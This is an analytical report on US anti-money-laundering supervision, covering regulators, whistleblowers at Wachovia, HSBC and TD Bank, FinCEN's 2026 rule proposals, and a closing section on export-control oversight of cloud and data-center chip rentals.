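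The IRS's BSA program shrank from about 375 full-time positions to 288 between 2014 and 2016. We found no newer figure for the program alone, but the IRS lost 25% of its workforce during 2025, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). Newsday listed the small business and self-employed office, which houses the BSA program, among the offices with the biggest losses. The number of examination and collection staff, who mostly deal with taxes, fell by more than a third between the end of fiscal 2024 and January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Unless the IRS protected its BSA examiners, the program is probably smaller now than when TIGTA found it had minimal impact.

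The HSBC case suggests that understaffing affects what examiners find more than what senior officials do about it. So the recent cuts are more likely to make examiners miss problems than to make senior officials more reluctant to act.

### Would a single regulator do better?

One agency with authority over banks and non-banks could follow the Houston courier's money from the grocery store to Mexico City, and could fine the store as well as examine it. Banks also could not switch to another regulator, as HSBC did in 2004, which would remove the risk of mistakes when one regulator hands a bank over to another.

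On the other hand, a single regulator's mistakes would affect every bank, and outsiders would have no other regulator to compare it with. They could tell that the OCC was unusually reluctant to cite pillar violations only because the FDIC and the Federal Reserve enforced the same requirements differently.

Several agencies can also correct one another directly, but a second opinion is of limited use if nobody has to respond to it. The Federal Reserve rated HSBC's US holding company lower than the OCC rated its bank, which suggested that the OCC's rating might be too generous. But the Federal Reserve issued no order of its own until October 2010, when the OCC acted too.

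A second agency is also of limited use if it relies on the first one's opinion, as the Federal Reserve may have done when it approved the sale of Wachovia in 2008. Many state-chartered banks have a more useful arrangement, in which federal and state examiners take turns and each form their own view of the whole bank, so a difference between their ratings is informative.

In most of the AML system, by contrast, agencies examine different firms, or different levels of the same group, so they do little to check each other's work. Still, divided responsibility explains little of the delay at the four banks, because the OCC was the main federal supervisor of all four and knew that it was. The division did more harm among non-banks, where the IRS could find violations but do almost nothing about them.

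### A larger role for FinCEN

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to give itself more influence over the bank regulators. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) describes the aim as "enhancing FinCEN's role" in supervision and enforcement. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that a regulator would have to give FinCEN's director at least 30 days' written notice before starting a significant AML supervisory action, except in urgent cases. The director could then review and comment on the plan, and would consider, among other things, whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information and whether it uses innovative tools such as AI effectively. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules.

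The notice would fix part of what went wrong over Wells Fargo, because FinCEN would hear about a planned action in time to comment. It could also make treatment more consistent across agencies. But a regulator would have to give notice only when it wanted to act. At HSBC, Riggs and TD Bank, the problem was that the OCC went years without acting, and FinCEN might still not hear about such a case under the proposal. It would be more useful to make regulators explain to FinCEN why they had left a serious criticism open for two years.

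The proposal could also discourage action. FinCEN describes its role as giving input, but WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it a "gatekeeper". OCC examiners who wanted an order would have to expect questions from FinCEN as well as from their own superiors. The proposal also sets a higher bar for action. If a bank has designed an adequate program, FinCEN and the agencies acting for it would generally take significant action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry out the program.

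Some lawyers expect the opposite effect on penalties. FinCEN concluded only two AML enforcement actions in 2025, while bank regulators, states and the Justice Department concluded an estimated 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. If FinCEN sees every planned action, it may join more of them and add its own fines. It is unclear whether FinCEN has enough staff to review every notice properly within 30 days, since the notices would cover serious supervisory criticisms as well as orders.

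The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal, and in July its board voted 6–1 for a version that leaves out the consultation with FinCEN, the law firm Davis Polk reported. This version would cover 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). The board, which now consults FinCEN informally, asked for comments on whether to add the consultation.

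Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026), he objected that nobody had defined "significant or systemic" and worried that the standard would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to establish whether a bank's program complied with the rule. The agencies' loose terminology has already caused trouble, and another undefined term could easily cause more. The rules were still proposals in late October, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If the agencies adopt them unchanged, FinCEN will get advance notice of a planned action against a national bank but not against a state-chartered bank that the Federal Reserve supervises.

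## What did whistleblowers report before regulators acted?

Examiners see a bank's business units a few weeks at a time, while its employees see them every day. At Wachovia and TD Bank, employees recognized serious problems years before the OCC issued an order. Most told only their managers, so examiners may never have heard the warnings.

### Martin Woods at Wachovia

Woods joined Wachovia's London office in 2005 as its AML officer for the United Kingdom, after 18 years in British law enforcement. In October 2006 he filed reports about traveler's checks from Mexican exchange houses. The checks were for large amounts, had consecutive numbers and were badly endorsed, according to the Barron's article *Blowing the Whistle -- and Paying the Price*. Six months earlier, FinCEN had warned banks about consecutively numbered checks from exchange houses.

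Woods told The Nation, for *The Wachovia Whistleblower*, that a senior manager in Miami called the reports "defensive and undeserved" and that he came under pressure to stop blocking transactions and develop a better understanding of Mexico. Events soon supported his suspicions. In May 2007 the DEA seized $11 million that one exchange house, Casa de Cambio Puebla, held at Wachovia in Miami. That November the Mexican authorities closed the exchange house and arrested an executive whom they accused of managing money for the Sinaloa Cartel.

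Some of what Woods alleged remains unproven. In July 2007 about ten exchange houses stopped sending checks to London, and he suspected that colleagues had tipped them off. Wachovia said its own inquiries found no evidence of this. The exchange houses could also have stopped because the DEA had just seized Puebla's money and Wachovia had begun closing some of their accounts.

Wachovia started disciplinary proceedings against Woods in August 2008, telling him that his conduct could expose the bank to "potential regulatory jeopardy" and large fines. He took the bank to an employment tribunal that December, claiming that his bosses had bullied and demoted him. In its defense, Wachovia conceded that he had been right to report and block suspicious transactions, but said he communicated poorly with his boss and left assignments unfinished. The Independent's *Wells Fargo set to settle money-laundering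 case* reported that the bank paid him an undisclosed sum in May 2009 and that both sides agreed not to discuss the case. The tribunal therefore never decided whether Wachovia had retaliated.

On March 19, 2010, a week after the OCC signed its order against Wachovia, Comptroller John Dugan wrote to thank Woods for his role in the government's actions. Dugan said such actions "would not be possible" without people like Woods.

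Investigators had been tracing wires through Wachovia since June 2005, so Woods did not start the criminal case. It is unclear when the OCC first saw his reports, because he worked in Britain and sent them to its Serious Organised Crime Agency rather than to FinCEN. He said the OCC and the Federal Reserve spent a lot of time on his reports after he contacted the DEA through the US embassy in London. The Nation's article places that contact early in the investigation, but the same reporter later dated it to late 2007 in The Observer.

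The OCC could have used Woods's reports in 2006. It had sent FinCEN's warning to all its examiners that July, and the reports would have shown them which bank to look at. Wachovia kept some of the exchange houses as customers for another year.

### Everett Stern and John Cruz at HSBC

Stern worked in anti-money-laundering compliance at HSBC Bank USA for two years. He says the bank let hundreds of millions of dollars move between a Gambian supermarket company under US sanctions and a Lebanese business whose owners the Treasury had designated as financiers of terrorism. He also says his superiors ignored him when he reported this.

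His complaint about how the bank handled alerts is better supported. American Banker's *HSBC Whistle-Blower Presses for New Laundering Probe* describes an internal email in which an AML manager praised staff in Delaware for clearing a large number of alerts and listed who had closed the most that week. The email suggests that managers rewarded speed, which an examiner who saw only a shrinking backlog could easily have missed. It doesn't prove that anyone closed an alert improperly.

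The OCC widened its review of HSBC in 2009, after hearing from criminal investigators. Everett Stern made his disclosures in 2010, so it is doubtful that they led to the bank's $1.9 billion settlement in 2012, as he claims on his website. They may have strengthened the existing case. After the settlement he gave the authorities documents that he said showed further violations, according to American Banker's *HSBC Whistle-Blower Launches Congressional Run*. No new case based on them has come to light.

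The evidence for Cruz's account is thinner. He was a vice president who managed customer relationships for HSBC in New York until the bank fired him in 2010, officially for poor performance. He said he had found hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions in a bank computer system, and he gave about 1,000 pages of records to WND (2012), a conservative website that has also promoted conspiracy theories. The IRS acknowledged receiving a whistleblower claim from him, but that does not confirm his allegations.

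Cruz took his material to several government agencies. People's Pundit Daily, another partisan outlet, reported that the material ended up back with HSBC's investigators. If that is true, the agencies asked the bank to judge an accusation against itself. No public finding confirms or refutes Cruz's allegations, and it is not known whether the OCC ever saw his records.

### Warnings inside TD Bank

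TD Bank's employees left a much better record, because prosecutors obtained their messages. *Principal Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, a speech announcing the guilty plea, lists employees alongside regulators and consultants among those who had warned the bank about its monitoring. AML staff joked about the monitoring system's failings. Courthouse News reported that in one exchange, a manager in the global AML group called the bank an "easy target".

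Warnings at the branches concerned particular customers. One TD Bank employee in midtown Manhattan processed about 1,680 official checks, worth more than $92 million in total, for Da Ying Sze's network. He continued even after a colleague warned him that the activity looked like money laundering, and even though he knew the bank had closed other accounts linked to Sze, according to *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty*, a notice from the FDIC's inspector general.

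There is no public evidence that any of these employees went to the OCC. One of them might have done so confidentially, and a commentator at Corporate Compliance Insights wondered whether insiders had helped build the case.

The employees who raised the unmonitored ACH payments and checks in 2012, 2019 and 2020 could probably have given the most useful tip. Any of them could have told the OCC in a single email what its examiners apparently did not learn until about 2024. The branch staff could have helped investigators catch Sze sooner, but they probably didn't know that the bank had switched off its monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits.

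### What can a whistleblower gain or lose?

For most of this period, bank employees had little financial reason to report a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act. Congress changed the terms twice:

| | Before 2021 | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award | 25% of the money collected or $150,000, whichever was less | 30% of the money collected | 30% |
| Smallest award | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | 10% |
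| Source of the money | Appropriations | Appropriations | A fund that receives penalties |
| Laws covered | BSA | BSA | BSA and sanctions laws |

The old whistleblower scheme produced only "de minimis" activity, according to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), the proposed rule for the new one. A whistleblower can now earn far more. FinCEN's penalty against TD Bank was about $757 million after credits, so a tip that led to it could have been worth $76 million to $227 million. The higher figure is about three quarters of the $300 million award fund that McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) describes.

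The government pays whistleblowers only when their tips lead to large penalties. FinCEN or the Justice Department must win an action worth more than $1 million, and under the proposed rule forfeited money would not count. At Wachovia, forfeiture made up more than two thirds of the $160 million total. An OCC penalty would apparently count only if FinCEN or the Justice Department also won a case based on the same tip. A whistleblower whose tip led the OCC to make a bank fix its program early, before any fine, would get nothing, even though that would be better for the public than a large penalty ten years later.

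FinCEN also wants to make compliance staff, auditors and senior officers wait 120 days after learning of a problem before they can report it for an award. The delay gives the bank time to investigate and report the problem itself. It would rarely matter in a case like TD Bank's, where the gap lasted more than a decade, but it could make a tip about an examination in progress useless.

The insider at Rabobank, for example, sent the tip less than four months after the bank hired the consultant whose findings it was hiding. A compliance officer who had to wait 120 days could not have sent it in time. FinCEN asked for comments on whether such people should be eligible for an award when they reasonably believe that their employer will impede an investigation. An exception that also waived the wait would solve most of this problem.

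Protection from retaliation has a larger gap. The 2020 Act forbids employers to punish whistleblowers, including people who report only to their employer, even as part of their job. It lets workers complain to the Labor Department and in some cases sue. However, these protections do not apply to insured banks and credit unions, which older laws cover. The law for banks, section 1831j of title 12, protects employees who take information to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. It does not mention employees who tell only their managers, as most of the known TD Bank whistleblowers did.

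Even a legal victory might not restore a whistleblower's career. In 2012 Coutts, a British private bank, offered Woods a job and then withdrew the offer. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Woods sued, claiming that Coutts withdrew it because he had blown the whistle at Wachovia.

### The award program so far

FinCEN received an average of 87 original tips a year from 2021 to 2024. The number grew more than sixfold from the first year to the second, then nearly doubled in the third. About 61% of tipsters later added more information, and about 3% applied for an award. Around a fifth of the tips up to February 2025 had also gone to other whistleblower programs, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026).

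FinCEN opened a dedicated tip portal in February 2026 and published its proposed whistleblower rule on April 1. It received 150 comments before the comment period closed in June. It will not process or pay awards until the rule is final, according to its *Whistleblower Program* web page. In September it published a bulletin, listed by Newsroom America, that asked for tips on Iranian finance and mentioned possible awards. No final rule or payment had become public by early December 2026, almost six years after Congress created the program.

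The number of tips is therefore weak evidence of how well large awards would work. Older programs do pay awards. The IRS has paid whistleblowers $1.4 billion since 2007 and recovered more than $8 billion with their help. In September 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). Tax cases are an imperfect comparison, though, because a good tax tip leads directly to money that someone owes the government.

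A bank employee has to consider the odds of receiving an award as well as its size. FinCEN brings few AML enforcement actions, and it would pay only after collecting the penalty and resolving any appeals over the award. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced an up-front award for fraud tips that lead to criminal charges. Earlier payment might suit AML cases too, since they often take years.

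### What can tips add to an examination?

Some tips are wrong, and others come from former employees with a grievance. Checking 1,000 pages of transactions like Cruz's takes skilled people away from other work. FinCEN proposes to bar anyone who sends three frivolous or fraudulent tips. The volume looks manageable for now, because even twice the current number would be less than one tip per working day, but large awards could attract many more.

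Good documents don't guarantee a sustained investigation. BuzzFeed News reported that whistleblowers gave the FBI transaction spreadsheets and client lists from Standard Chartered, a British bank, but that the resulting investigation was short-lived.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency has ignored a tip or is quietly building a case. Bank employees may give a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, law enforcement or the bank's regulator, but they can't show it to a reporter or reveal that it exists. The government doesn't have to tell a whistleblower what it has done with a tip.

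A tip's usefulness also depends on where the employee works. Woods saw traveler's checks in London, but most of the exchange houses' money moved by wire through accounts managed from Miami. Stern saw alerts in Delaware. Neither man could have measured how much his bank left unmonitored. The TD Bank employees who knew about the ACH gap could describe a bank-wide failure because they understood what the monitoring system received. A regulator looking for sources should probably focus most on the people who run a bank's monitoring software.

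Insiders can also explain why a control failed. An examiner can find a backlog or a missing data feed in a bank's records, but may not learn that managers knew about the problem and chose not to fix it. Woods could describe how managers had reacted to his warnings, and the tip at Rabobank exposed a deception.

Tips are less useful when senior officials are reluctant to act on what they already know, as they were in 2008 when former employees of HSBC's embassy-banking business went to the OCC.

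## Has the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 changed supervision?

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, was meant to make examiners judge whether a bank's anti-money-laundering program works rather than whether its files are complete. The regulation that would apply this to bank examinations was still a proposal in late October 2026, so examiners have worked mostly under the old program rules for almost six years.

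### The complaint about paperwork

An examiner can check in an afternoon whether a bank has a written policy, a training log and a recent audit, but finding out how much laundering the bank missed is far harder. Banks complained that examiners graded them on what was easy to check, and said they responded by producing more of those documents.

SARs have a similar problem. A cautious bank files one when in doubt, because regulators can punish it for failing to file but it risks little by filing a useless report.

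Congress wanted more feedback between investigators and banks, so that banks could concentrate on work that helps law enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar concern more bluntly in an October 2025 speech, criticizing supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" (quoted in FinCEN's proposed rule, 2026).

This only partly describes the four banks. The OCC may have judged HSBC's compliance with its 2003 agreement by its paperwork, but most of the problems examiners criticized at HSBC and TD Bank were real. Examiners who cared only about results would have made many of the same criticisms, and their superiors would still have had to act on them.

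### What the Act requires

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| AML programs | The Treasury and bank regulators must take into account that programs should direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones |
| National priorities | The Treasury must publish a list of priorities and update it at least every four years, and examiners must check how banks use it |
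| Examiner training | Federal examiners who review BSA compliance must attend annual training, which covers crime patterns and why law enforcement needs the programs |
| Feedback | FinCEN must periodically tell banks, where practicable and in summary form, which SARs proved useful |
| New technology | The Treasury must set standards for how banks test the technology they use to comply |
| Use of reports | The Attorney General must report to the Treasury each year on how investigators use BSA filings |

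FinCEN published the first priorities in June 2021. The eight priorities include fraud, corruption, cybercrime and drug trafficking, and are so broad that most suspicious payments could fit at least one. An update was due by mid-2025, but FinCEN was still relying on the 2021 list when it proposed its program rule in April 2026. FinCEN confirmed in its fact sheet that banks do not have to build the priorities into their programs until a final rule takes effect.

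Banks still seem unhappy with the feedback. In July 2026 the American Bankers Association asked Congress for improvements, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to finalize revised beneficial ownership reporting rule ‘very soon’* (2026).

### How the definition of "effective" changed

FinCEN began work on an effectiveness standard before Congress passed the Act. In September 2020 it asked the public whether to define an effective program as one that reasonably mitigates the bank's risks, complies with the recordkeeping and reporting rules, and gives the authorities information "with a high degree of usefulness". Many of the 111 comments supported the general idea.

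In July 2024 FinCEN proposed a rule requiring programs to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed". Each bank would have based its program on a formal risk assessment, with its board overseeing the program. Many of the 86 comments were critical. Banks wanted clear permission to spend less on low risks, but the draft only required them to consider both higher and lower risks when allocating resources. They feared that examiners would still penalize them for cutting back. Other commenters thought the risk assessment would become another compliance formality.

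FinCEN withdrew that proposal in April 2026 and replaced it. Under the new version, a program is effective if it is "established and maintained in accordance with applicable requirements". A bank establishes a program by designing one with all the required parts and keeping the design current, and maintains it by carrying it out "in all material respects".

The definition no longer includes the 2020 test of usefulness. Usefulness would instead be one of the factors FinCEN's director weighs when deciding whether to act against a bank, or when reviewing another agency's plan to do so. A bank could therefore meet FinCEN's definition of an effective program without any evidence that its reports had helped an investigator. There is a fair reason for this, since banks don't control what investigators do with their reports, and a small bank with low-risk customers may have little to report.

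*Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), an article on the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, points out that many core elements of the proposal reflect longstanding requirements. This is true of the parts of a program, which would barely change. The larger change is the higher bar for enforcement. Once a bank has properly established its program, regulators would need to find a "significant or systemic failure" before acting against it.

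The comment period closed on June 9, 2026. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalized it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Even if FinCEN finalized the rule in December 2026, it would not bind banks until December 2027, nearly seven years after the Act became law.

### One bank, two examiners

A hypothetical bank near the Mexican border has 40 trading companies as its riskiest customers. They move $2 billion a year through the bank, including $1.2 billion by scanned check. The bank's monitoring software receives their wires but not their scanned checks.

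| Evidence | Checklist examiner | Effectiveness examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Written program | The board approved it this year, so it passes | Reads it to learn what the bank intends to monitor |
| Training | Every employee took the course, so it passes | Asks staff what they would do with a stack of consecutively numbered checks |
| Independent test | The auditors finished on time, so it passes | Asks whether the auditors traced payments into the software |
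| Alerts | Analysts closed all of them within 30 days, so they pass | Finds that three quarters concern small local accounts |
| Monitoring | The policy covers "all products", so it passes | Finds that the software misses 60% of the trading companies' money |
| Conclusion | Satisfactory | The bank is not watching most of its riskiest business |

The regulators' manual has required some transaction testing in every examination since 2005, so it is an exaggeration to say that examiners only work through a checklist. But an examiner who samples only wires could still reach the same conclusion as one who uses only a checklist.

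Under the April 2026 proposal, the second examiner should usually prevail. FinCEN wrote that it did not want to permit "paper programs". Its examples of failure include monitoring systems that, like the one here, do not capture "material volumes or types of transactions".

The bank could reply that it left out scanned checks on purpose because its risk assessment rated them low-risk. FinCEN believes that banks know their own risks best, and does not want examiners second-guessing their reasonable decisions. The examiner would then have to show that the rating was unreasonable, which takes more evidence than showing that the checks were left out.

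### The case for letting banks shift resources

The invented bank's analysts spend most of their time on small local accounts. If the bank moved half of these analysts to the trading companies, it would probably find more crime at no extra cost. Under the old approach, its managers might hesitate, because an examiner could easily notice a neglected low-risk alert but might never notice that the trading companies got too little attention.

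FinCEN (2026) argues in a summary of the proposal that flexibility would move programs away from a "check-the-box" exercise. It has made a similar choice with one of its own orders, which makes money-services businesses near the southwest border report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. Morrison Foerster reported that FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026 but dropped the California and Arizona counties and limited it to particular zip codes in the remaining counties.

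FinCEN also hopes that banks will stop closing the accounts of whole categories of customers. This could reduce money laundering as well as unfairness. When other banks dropped Mexican exchange houses, the business moved to Wachovia, which was badly equipped to monitor it.

### The danger of deferring to the bank

A risk-based program depends on accurate risk ratings. When HSBC exempted wires from countries it rated as lower risk, it was on paper spending less effort on low risks, as supporters of the proposal recommend.

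FinCEN would still expect examiners to ask whether a bank's spending decisions are consistent with a reasonably designed risk assessment. If examiners do this by comparing the bank's budget with its own risk assessment, they will be checking paperwork again. TD Bank's later risk assessments wrongly listed domestic ACH payments as covered by monitoring, so a budget consistent with those assessments would have left the payments unmonitored.

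Internal and outside auditors would get similar instructions. FinCEN wants them to use objective criteria and not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. This may prevent some pointless arguments, but a bank could also use it to dismiss an auditor's objection that an exemption is too generous.

The higher bar could be a particular problem for an agency that examines one business at a time. FinCEN contrasts systemic failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Most of HSBC's 83 MRAs would have looked isolated when examiners wrote them, and only someone who looked at them together could have called the failure systemic.

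As a safeguard, the proposal would require a bank to promptly update its risk assessment when it knows, or has reason to know, that its risks have changed significantly. If the bank lets its program go out of date, FinCEN could treat the program as no longer properly established, and the bank would lose the protection of the higher bar.

FinCEN also lists examiners' informal suggestions among the ways a bank can learn that its program is failing, and warns that a bank that ignores such signs risks an enforcement action. But the OCC and FDIC's August 2026 supervision rule requires examiners to tell banks that they need not act on observations, so a compliance officer could reasonably be unsure whether the bank can safely ignore an informal suggestion.

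### How often do investigators use the reports?

Most investigations seem to use bank reports. The IRS puts the share at 94% for its criminal cases. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, and more than 72% of their staff said they had used the reports banks file in investigations from 2015 through 2018.

Few suspicious activity reports (SARs) lead to any visible result. In a survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, the banks that tracked law enforcement follow-up reported it for a median of 4% of their SARs.

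These findings are compatible. Suppose banks file a million reports and investigators open 100 cases, reading 50 different reports for each. Every case uses reports, but investigators read only 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. Supporters of the current system tend to cite the share of cases that use reports, and its critics the share of reports that investigators read.

The 4% probably understates the value of SARs, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Reports can also be more useful in combination. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 filings that identified about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams involving digital assets. Perhaps few of those filings would have justified an investigation on their own.

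None of these figures shows whether banks have become more effective since 2021. To judge that, FinCEN would need to know how useful each bank's reports were each year and what the bank had failed to report. The Attorney General's annual reports could help FinCEN assess usefulness, but not what banks failed to report, because investigators can count only the reports that banks filed.

### The changes that did take effect

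While the program rule was pending, regulators made smaller changes, most of which reduced what banks must do. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed, in answers to common questions about SARs, that a bank need not document a decision not to file one. This saves work on thousands of harmless alerts, but it also leaves examiners with less evidence of why a bank did not file. In February 2026 the OCC introduced lighter AML examination procedures for community banks.

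FinCEN also relaxed the rules on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. From 2018, banks had to identify these people each time a company opened an account. In February 2026, FinCEN lifted this requirement for additional accounts.

On November 17, 2026 it proposed to make that relief permanent, along with two changes that carry out President Trump's Executive Order 14406, "Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System". The order told the Treasury to propose stronger customer checks against financial crime risks that it linked to unlawful immigration. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would:

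- confirm that banks may ask beneficial owners about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it
- stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number

Bessent argued that the proposal would cut unnecessary burden and help banks combat risk (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). The heads of the OCC and the FDIC also welcomed it. Comptroller Jonathan Gould called reducing burden and maintaining strong safeguards "complementary goals" (Newsroom America, *Comptroller Gould Backs FinCEN Plan to Streamline Customer Due Diligence Rules*, 2026).

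WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same ownership information repeatedly, but calls the other changes politically controversial. It warns banks that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why they asked customers about immigration and whether they shared the answers. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The proposal would have done little about the failures at TD Bank. Branch staff could already see that Da Ying Sze was bringing in the cash, and customers' immigration status did not affect whether the bank's software received their payments.

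Two other decisions in 2026 matter more for independent checks on banks. In August FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, and it will delete what US persons had already reported, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. This spares millions of small businesses some paperwork, but it also means a bank's own file may be the only record of who owns an American shell company, with no federal list to compare it against.

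FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 plan to lower the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported. The plan would have cut the threshold from $3,000 to $250 and covered transfers like the $2,500 payments that the Houston courier split among four grocery stores.

### Would the new standard have exposed HSBC's or TD Bank's gaps?

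The proposed rule would have given a determined OCC examiner a good argument against HSBC by mid-2006. The examiner could have said that FinCEN's warning that April about cash smuggled into Mexico gave HSBC reason to know its low risk rating for the country was wrong, and that its program was out of date until it changed the rating. HSBC did not change it until 2009. The examiner would still have needed the support of the OCC's managers.

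TD Bank's conduct matches FinCEN's examples of failure even more closely. Examiners who knew how much the bank's software missed could hardly have called the failure isolated, but that was hard to know. The proposal does not require a bank to calculate what share of its business it monitors or to report that share to examiners.

Measuring the usefulness of SARs would not have fixed this problem, because a bank can file excellent reports on the few transactions it screens. No score based on the SARs that U.S. Bank filed would have revealed the 2,121 it had missed.

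An effectiveness standard would have required data on monitoring coverage for each product, by number and value of transactions, a reason for every large exclusion, and regular below-threshold testing. An examiner who saw that TD Bank's monitoring covered 2% or less of domestic ACH payments in 2012 could have objected without a theory of effectiveness.

The proposal already requires banks to document their risks, so FinCEN could require these figures in the final rule without creating much new process. A dishonest bank could still falsify them. But under such a rule, TD Bank's managers would have had to put a false number in writing, whereas in fact they could avoid the subject.

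## Who can check cloud and data-center operators today?

No US agency supervises cloud and data-center operators the way the OCC supervises national banks. No regulator charters them, rates them or keeps examiners on their premises. Governments can get information about parts of the business under other laws, mostly export controls on chips.

An overseer of compute would want to know who holds large numbers of advanced chips, who rents them, and whether those customers are breaking export controls or AI safety rules. In late 2026 the answers sit in different places:

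| Question | Who can answer it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips? | Chipmakers and server makers know their direct buyers, and export officials can request sales records | Chips that a buyer resells or moves |
| Who rents them? | The data-center operator | Customers behind resellers and shell companies |
| Does the customer break export rules? | Export officials, if they learn who ultimately owns the customer | Rentals that nobody reports |
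| Does the work break AI safety rules? | The model's developer and, in the European Union, the European Commission | Developers who stay quiet |

### From shipping chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, has the strongest powers. Since October 2022 it has required licenses to send the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement left exporters unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

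BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries requires a license wherever the subsidiaries are, which had been in doubt. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a possible 18-month enforcement gap before the confirmation, though officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

A Chinese company could also legally rent chips that were illegal to ship to China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

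BIS narrowed this exemption on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers already serving such customers at that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is US-owned.

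"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer, faster chips.

BIS applies this limit to a data center, or to several that operate as one system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 H100s from each of four unrelated data centers that have no other Chinese customers. Each data center stays under the limit, but the company has 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit. BIS could argue that the four sites counted as one if the company linked them for a single training run, but the argument would be much harder if it used them for separate jobs, such as answering different users'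 questions. Money launderers similarly split cash among several firms to keep the amount at each one below a threshold.

The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. A data center that wants more chips now has good reason to find out who owns its customers, but a supplier that receives false assurances about them may never learn the truth. Wiley describes the new controls as covering certain foreign data-center activities, so a Chinese customer renting from a data center in Virginia may well fall outside them.

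### The customer checks that never took effect

An earlier BIS proposal, from January 2024, would have covered the data center in Virginia. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, keep records, and certify compliance each year. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. These requirements are close to banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duty.

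The proposal also included a report somewhat like a SAR. A provider would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This duty depended on the model's size and potential capabilities, so it would have applied even if the provider didn't suspect a crime.

The proposal's identity checks relied on a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, while its training reports relied on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS could presumably still finalize the identity-check rule, but it does not appear to have done so. A second BIS proposal, from September 2024, would have required US developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter. It relied on the same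 AI order and also stalled.

California nearly imposed a similar duty. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Bills in Congress and duties in Europe

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would let BIS control remote access to chips directly, instead of regulating rentals through its power over shipping. The bill was not law when BIS issued the November rule.

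The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. There is no public sign that it has become law. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to which only that chip can produce the correct reply, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. The test does not show who is using the chip remotely.

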